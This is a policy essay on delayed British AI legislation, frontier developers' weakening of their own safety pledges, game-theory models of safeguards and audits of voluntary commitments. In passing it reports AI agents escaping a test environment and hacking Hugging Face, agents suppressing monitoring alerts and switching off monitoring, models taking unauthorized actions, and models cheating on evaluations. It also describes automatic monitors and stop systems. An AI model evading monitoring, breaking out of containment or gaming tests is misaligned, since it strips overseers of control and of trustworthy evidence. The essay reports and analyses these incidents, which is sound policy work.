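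Voluntary testing then failed for a time. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing frontier models, and Narayan could not announce until 12 October that the institute had resumed its work, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. A British law could not have overruled the US government, but it could have barred companies from selling untested models in Britain, giving them a reason to press the White House for an exception.

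Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over AI companies and the EU's power to shape markets. This is a fair reason for modest rules, but a duty to allow testing that most developers already accepted was very modest. The public would probably not have objected either. In a survey that Mediafax cites, 88% of respondents wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

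In October Narayan said "we will legislate wherever necessary" and announced changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, including ways to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting duty might fall only on the organisations hit by AI attacks, such as hospitals or water companies. A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would go much further and ban artificial superintelligence, but it has no government backing, and bills without it rarely pass.

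On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called for international agreement on guardrails and asked companies to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The same announcement committed the government to passing the cybersecurity bill but did not mention a bill for frontier developers.

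The British delay is not strictly erosion, because there was never a rule to erode. It can't be sequencing either. The EU named a date, a missing standard and an authority to appoint, so anyone can check in 2027 whether it has done what it said. British ministers have said only that they will legislate when voluntary arrangements prove inadequate, and they have not defined "inadequate". The American block on testing did not lead them to publish a bill. A draft with a start date, or a stated event that would trigger one, would be the first sign that they are preparing to keep the 2024 promise.

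## How AI developers changed their own safety commitments under competition

Britain relies on frontier developers to submit their models for testing voluntarily, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Both approaches depend on companies' promises, which companies can rewrite when competition makes them hard to keep. The clearest example is Anthropic, which pledged in 2023 not to build models that it could not make safe. In February 2026 it turned the most demanding parts of that pledge into recommendations for the whole industry. Later that year it slowed some of its own work and called for laws that would slow other developers too.

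### The pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. Version 2.1 (2025) summarized it as a commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company tested its models against capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A model that reached a threshold needed stronger protection against misuse and theft.

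Under its policy, if Anthropic couldn't provide the required protection at once or find an equally good temporary measure, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until Anthropic's security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

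The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version widened the exception to cover another developer reaching a dangerous capability, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards, if that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

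Anthropic also changed smaller parts of its policy. In October 2024 it began testing for new capabilities every six months instead of every three, saying that the shorter interval had rushed the work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May it stopped requiring its next level of security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It gave a reason each time, and some changes made the policy stronger. The October 2024 version, for example, added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. The smaller changes before 2026 were therefore mixed, but the wider exception clearly made the pledge easier to abandon.

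### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within seven months of Anthropic's second version, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both published competitor clauses of their own.

| Policy | What a rival does | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Brings a global catastrophe close through reckless development | Loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
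| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Lower its safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Doesn't adopt similar protocols | Hold back from adopting its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, if it says so publicly, finds no meaningful rise in overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival |

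OpenAI's clause has the tightest conditions because it doesn't let the company's safeguards fall below those of the rival that triggered it. But the least careful serious competitor still determines how far they can fall. Google DeepMind's clause requires the least from rivals, since their inaction is enough to trigger it. The dates are consistent with the companies copying one another, but all three faced the same rivals and could have reached the same conclusion separately.

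Anthropic's 2024 footnote and OpenAI's clause both depend on *marginal risk*, the amount that one company adds to a danger that already exists. Suppose five developers each create an independent 2% chance of catastrophe a year. The total annual risk is about 9.6%, and it falls only to 7.8% if one of them stops. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would make little difference, but if all five act on that reasoning, the risk remains at 9.6%, when it would be zero if they all stopped.

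### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but a company that is careful alone may lose out. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

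The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the lower biological weapons threshold, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. The policy changes much more for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The 2025 policy required such a model to have at least enough security to stop hostile states from stealing its weights. Version 3.0 makes that level of security a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment, improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards, and publish its findings for outside review.

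The policy also introduced two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. The company must also disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report.

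The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that a public goal can be useful without being binding, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

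Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. Later that month it strengthened oversight by giving the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, with version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed the group of employees entitled to see unredacted reports to at least 200, citing the sensitivity of some information.

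Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is now met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects progress at double the normal rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly because of automation. If a normal year makes AI nine times better on some measure of computing power and efficiency, a doubled year makes it 81 times better. Under the July text, steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. That is a sensible way to look for a runaway process, but AI could be doing most of the research before the threshold applies.

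Under the new competitor clauses, which are in an appendix, Anthropic must delay if it has or will soon have a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its safeguards match theirs. It must also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost, but it doesn't necessarily have to delay.

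In the situation Anthropic is most worried about, a close race against a careless competitor, its policy requires no delay, although the company says it would "strongly consider" one.

### When is it worth keeping a safeguard?

A simple game shows why a company that wants everyone to be careful might still loosen its own safeguards. Two firms each decide whether to keep an expensive safeguard. The numbers are one firm's pay-offs, including profit and any value it places on safety.

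| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the safeguard | 4 | 0 |
| Firm loosens | 3 | 3 |

Both firms do best if both keep the safeguard, which gives each a payoff of 4. A firm that loosens gets 3 whatever its rival does, and a firm that keeps the safeguard while its rival loosens falls behind and gets nothing. If a firm thinks its rival will keep the safeguard with probability *p*, keeping its own is worth 4*p* on average, so it should do so only if *p* is above 75%. Two firms that each think the other is 70% likely to keep the safeguard will both loosen and get 3, although both would have preferred 4.

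Safeguards are harder to sustain when there are more competitors. If a firm has four rivals and gets the payoff of 4 only when all of them are careful, keeping its own safeguard is worthwhile only if the chance of that exceeds 75%. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to keep the safeguard, each must be more than 93% likely to do so.

Verification helps by changing what a firm believes about its rival. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is 50% likely to be careful. Keeping the safeguard then has an average payoff of 2, so the firm loosens it. Now suppose inspectors always pass careful firms and catch 70% of careless ones. Out of 100 such rivals, the 50 careful ones pass, and so do 15 of the 50 careless ones. A rival that passes is careful with probability 50/65, or 77%, and the firm keeps its safeguard. If the inspectors caught only 60% of careless firms, the probability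 would be 71% and the firm would still loosen its safeguard. An honest and fairly good inspection regime can therefore fail to change a firm's decision.

Verification isn't enough if a firm gains by overtaking a careful rival. Suppose loosening a safeguard is worth 5 to the firm when its rival keeps its own safeguard and 3 when the rival doesn't, and keeping the safeguard is worth less in each case. The firm then does better by loosening, even if it knows the rival is careful. A penalty can change this. If inspectors catch 70% of firms that loosen and fine each one 5, the average fine is 3.5, so loosening is worth only 1.5 against a careful rival and −0.5 against a careless one. The firm then does better by keeping its safeguard, provided that is worth more than these amounts. The penalty has to be large relative to what the firm gains, which SB 53's maximum of $1 million is unlikely to be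 for a company that makes billions.

In its appendix, Anthropic promises to keep strong safeguards if all its rivals do, which implies that it is playing the first game. Outsiders cannot confirm that it would keep this promise until all its rivals have strong safeguards. Anthropic might also care more about its lead than it expects to.

The game also shows how much the default matters. Under the 2025 footnote, Anthropic kept its safeguards unless a rival was dangerously careless. Under the 2026 appendix, it must delay only when it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or well behind. AI companies keep most of their research secret, so Anthropic normally can't tell, and in that case only the older text preserves the safeguard. Two firms following the older rule would both keep their safeguards until one of them noticed a lapse, or wrongly thought it had. Two firms following the newer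 rule could both loosen theirs and wait for evidence that never came.

Anthropic's promise to match "all" careful competitors has the same weakness as the game with four rivals, because the promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor can't show it has contained the risk.

### Was it honesty or a broken promise?

Supporters of version 3.0 see it as an honest account of what a single company can promise. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. A Fudan University summary of a report on pausing AI similarly says that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, so laboratories in several countries would have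 to stop together and verify that the others had stopped.

If Anthropic would have abandoned its pledge under pressure, it was better to say so in February than during a crisis, because governments and rivals might otherwise have counted on a pause. A voluntary policy can also do some good even if developers can abandon it, because legislators can more easily require a safeguard once several developers have shown that it is practical. SB 53, for example, wrote into law much of what frontier developers already did.

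Critics say Anthropic broke its word when keeping it began to matter. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, argues that the AI companies helped create the race they now cite as an excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports his view that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their promises into law. Anthropic can answer that it supported SB 53, but that law could not stop it from removing its own pledge.

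The game also supports the critics' concern that version 3.0 would encourage others to follow. If a rival had been 80% sure that Anthropic would keep its safeguards, and the change reduced this to 70%, the rival would now do better by loosening its own. Nobody has shown that any developer did so because of version 3.0, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had competitor clauses.

The critics' strongest objection is about timing. Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and the old policy already had an exception for it. The company could have kept the pledge and used the exception if a reckless rival appeared. Its best reply is that the exception was vague enough to cover almost any strong competitor, so the pledge gave the public false confidence. But that would have been a reason to tighten the exception as well as to drop the pledge.

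### The slowdown of summer 2026

Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training anyway, after their AI agents got into outside organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned researchers who normally train new models to safety and security work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its previous work. Axios noted that both companies had slowed down but "neither is stopping".

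OpenAI and Anthropic also added controls that work without an executive's decision. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that stops a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment. An automatic stop is harder to argue away under commercial pressure than a written pledge. But these systems stop only a particular piece of work, and the company can still develop the next model.

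The industry preferred to talk about "pacing", the word employees of frontier developers had used in their July letter, Pacing the Frontier. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake. He pointed out that AI companies had no formal agreement to do this. AI also had no equivalent of the race officials, who can see every car and punish drivers who ignore the flag.

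In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside each company with access similar to that of employees. He also called for democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

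*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy a rival's responsible practices because they don't want to lose employees and customers to it. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they rejected know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The evidence is his account of his own company, but OpenAI's promise fits it well. The same mechanism could also spread bad practices, because rivals that copy one another's commitments may copy the exceptions too.

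Evaluators matter especially because of version 3.0, which requires Anthropic to match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence that those competitors have contained the risk. Evaluators inside OpenAI and other companies could provide that evidence, which would make Anthropic's obligation more likely to apply. To do so, they must be able to tell rivals or the public what they found.

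An earlier review shows how difficult that may be. Anthropic invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic withheld much of the supporting detail from publication because it was commercially sensitive and might help others speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The same reasons for withholding detail will apply to embedded evaluators. Amodei says that these evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, but rivals will learn little until the evaluators report.

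### The threshold and the delay

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain.

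The determination brings some of the policy's duties closer to taking effect. Once a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and has important parts removed, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and publish an assessment. The requirement to delay is much less likely to apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Under the 2025 policy, the nearest equivalent threshold would have required security against theft by hostile states, however close the competition, unless Anthropic used the policy's footnote.

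On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model anyway, moving from November to January the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standard the model had to meet. The company was moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

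A six-week delay matters when the leading companies are only a few months apart, since it would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But it is small compared with the acceleration that METR found. Suppose Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at twice last year's speed for the other 46. It would still make 92 weeks' worth of last year's progress in one year, compared with 104 without the pause.

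The delay also bears on the argument over version 3.0, because it suggests that Anthropic may have been able to keep more of its old pledge than it claimed in February. It held back a model to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which is close to what the pledge required, and it did so without waiting for its rivals. However, the old policy could have required a pause of unknown length, and a company is more likely to accept a six-week delay when it chooses the timing. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so it could afford a delay better than most.

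Commercial motives may explain some of the new caution. As early as September, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. A slowdown would then appeal to companies only as long as investors and customers felt the same way.

The Future of Life Institute also condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Amodei responds that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and because he believes careful developers can build AI safely. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, objects in *On Dario’s Second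 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

### From promises to law

Amodei now says that voluntary action isn't enough and that only legislation can make every company comply. He proposes that developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it, use it internally or sell it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also require embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could take over its own improvement, and control the overall pace of development.

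These proposals go much further than SB 53. They would restore something like the duty to hold back that Anthropic removed from its own policy, and apply it to every American developer at once. This duty would act like the large fine in the game, which makes it safe to keep a safeguard whatever the rival does. It is also close to what Tegmark says the companies should have demanded years ago.

Hours later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, which proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) presents this as OpenAI echoing the call for guardrails, but the two companies have not endorsed the same rules. A limit on a system's intelligence requires a way to measure intelligence beyond the human level, whereas inspectors can already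 check whether a company has assessed a model before training it.

Company leaders can support strict laws in general while their lobbyists oppose each actual bill. Both companies would give better evidence of their support by endorsing a specific bill that includes powers to stop a model, and backing it through the amendments. The FRONTIER Act, which contains such a power, gives them an early chance to do so. Anthropic's own decision comes sooner. If it starts pre-training in January, outsiders will know whether the model met the higher standard only if the embedded evaluators can say what the standard was.

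## Whether AI companies did what they had promised

When Anthropic changed its pledge in 2026, it published the new text and defended it. A company can also leave a promise in place and ignore it, which is harder for outsiders to notice. Leading AI companies have made three joint sets of safety promises to governments since 2023. The table compares these with the duties in California's SB 53.

| Promise or duty | Companies | Deadline | Who checks |
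|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | None | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 20 | Publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Nobody |
| SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors the companies hire, and committees of their boards |

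### Two kinds of decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Conforming brings legitimacy and resources and makes survival more likely. When the expected structure doesn't suit the work, the organisation keeps the two apart and relaxes its internal controls, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying. A company may set up a safety committee because investors and officials expect one, while its engineers go on releasing models as before.

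Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsidered decoupling because organisations faced growing pressure to match practice to policy. They distinguished the classic kind, a gap between policy and practice, from a gap between means and ends. Café staff who initial the washroom cleaning sheet without cleaning show the first. Staff who clean every hour with the same dirty mop show the second, because they follow the rule without achieving its purpose.

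An inspector can find the first gap by comparing the rule with what people do. Finding the second requires evidence of results, which management researchers have begun to ask for. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to study how companies' social programmes affect the world, as well as whether companies carry them out. Measuring effects is especially hard for catastrophic AI risk, because a year without a catastrophe could result from good safeguards or from bad safeguards and some luck.

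### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

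The commitments came without dates or any way to monitor them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept them. They broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the 16 companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

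The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with its scores for individual companies.) All 16 had published their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

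These scores measure disclosure, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. A zero means that the team found no adequate public evidence, but a company might protect its weights well without publishing how. For example, a company that kept 27 of the 30 promises but published proof of only 15 would score 50%, while one that kept 20 and published proof of them all would score 67%.

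The scoring can also overstate how well companies did. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only eight made models that produce them. A company that made only text models could therefore get up to four of the 30 points for promises that required no action from it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team credited constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. The 53% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of promises the companies kept.

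The study also does not show that the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher scores mostly reflect what they were already doing.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

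Twenty companies signed the commitments associated with the Seoul AI summit. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris, explaining how it would do this.

Eight of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety framework had still not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. xAI published a draft by the deadline but did not finish its framework until August 2025.

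In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published. Their 65 weighted criteria drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power and covered how a company finds, analyses, treats and governs risks. The frameworks scored low, which the team said might be natural in a field so much younger than those industries. The team also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

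At least one framework was specific enough for a breach to be identified, and nobody could have identified it under a vaguer one. In late September 2025, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had released its Grok Code Fast 1 model soon after publishing its framework and, according to the company's own documents, had violated the framework's terms.

The promise not to develop dangerous models is the most important of the Seoul commitments and the hardest to judge. It makes no exception for competing with careless rivals, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since added competitor clauses to their frameworks. These clauses are hard to reconcile with what the companies signed. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed one, so it can relax its rules without formally breaking the promise.

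### Grading the companies

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies with 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C− on existential safety. The reviewers wrote that several updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened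 or abandoned their pledges to pause.

The index looks at more than disclosure, but its grades are a panel's opinion and can't be reproduced. Each of the seven reviewers decides how much weight to give an indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute is a campaign group, and one reviewer runs Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. A company could fairly object to the choice of reviewers, although these ties don't make the grades wrong.

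The grades also partly reflect the law of a company's home country. Z.ai, which has no published framework, ranks above xAI, which has one. The institute attributes much of Z.ai's rating to Chinese regulation. Counting regulation may be reasonable when assessing how safe a company is, but it makes the grades a poor measure of whether the company keeps its promises.

In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of tests, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material it was reading. Such tests are more direct evidence of how models behave than a company's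 own documents, but they can't show whether a developer carried out a promised risk assessment or restricted access to its weights. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so the tracker isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks.

### OpenAI and SB 53

SB 53 made it illegal for a company to violate its own safety framework, and the first prominent allegation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as a high cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Fortune,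 2026).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report it released with the model, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods.

OpenAI's reading is plausible, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to go rogue. But its timing is a problem, because a rule will seldom stop a release if the developer can explain what the rule means in the same document that announces the release. An amendment to SB 53, which the California State Assembly's staff listed among the bill's late changes, also protects misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and an ambiguous framework makes that defence easier. No regulator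 had publicly ruled on the allegation by early December.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. The group told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of human control. This claim is easier to settle because it depends less on what OpenAI meant by a phrase than on whether it published the documents.

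On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither claim depends on a law specific to AI. The hack had not triggered any disclosure rule, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains.

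Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack. No court has yet tested either side's claims.

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), part of Bonta's evidence is OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Prosecutors should be able to use such admissions, but doing so may lead other developers to admit less. SB 53 could reduce that temptation if it required every developer to report such failures, because staying silent would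 then also be risky.

The hack also shows that a company can keep a promise without achieving the promise's purpose. OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was testing their cyber abilities, which was one of the 2023 promises. Because the test environment was insecure, the test created the danger it was meant to reveal. A checklist of kept promises would still have credited OpenAI for the test.

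### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control the companies committed to. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will also assess the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

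Five of the six companies had already made the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing of models. The accord goes further by having outsiders examine a company's controls. When the companies met officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January too. No deadline has passed yet, so nobody can say whether the companies have kept this promise.

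Probably no one will be able to say in February whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish, six months after making a commitment, a report on what they had done. The accord's auditors will report to the board, and none of the four layers requires publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore pass audits of different difficulty, and the public would learn only that they had passed.

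The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It might still gain some legal force indirectly. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possibly unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. If a court accepted Bonta's argument that a broken safety promise deceives the public, a federal agency could try the same argument against a company that ignored the accord. Lawyers would then have a strong reason to keep the next accord vague.

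### Do weak promises improve practice anyway?

Defenders of voluntary promises can accept most of these failings and still argue that a company that publishes a framework has to hire people to write it, and that those people then have some influence. Employees and journalists can quote the framework back at executives. Over time, the company may come to do what it says.

The best evidence that companies did what they had promised is the number of safety frameworks. Before the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one, and by late 2025 there were 12. The companies had promised a specific document by a specific date, so the promise probably contributed to the increase. Grades have risen too. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety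 Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post relaying an IEEE Spectrum article. By July 2026, the top three companies all had a C or better. But the institute had added companies, and a different group of reviewers may grade differently, so a rise of about half a grade proves little.

Legal requirements may explain much of the improvement. The institute noted that companies published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The biggest developers are now legally required to publish a framework, and more of them do it well. During the same period, four leading companies weakened their voluntary promise to pause a dangerous model. If promises alone raised standards, that promise should have become stronger too.

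Although Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba did not, neither had published a framework as of June 2026, and the institute gave them almost the same advice. Two companies are too few to show whether signing matters, but in this case it made no visible difference without a law or public pressure to back it up.

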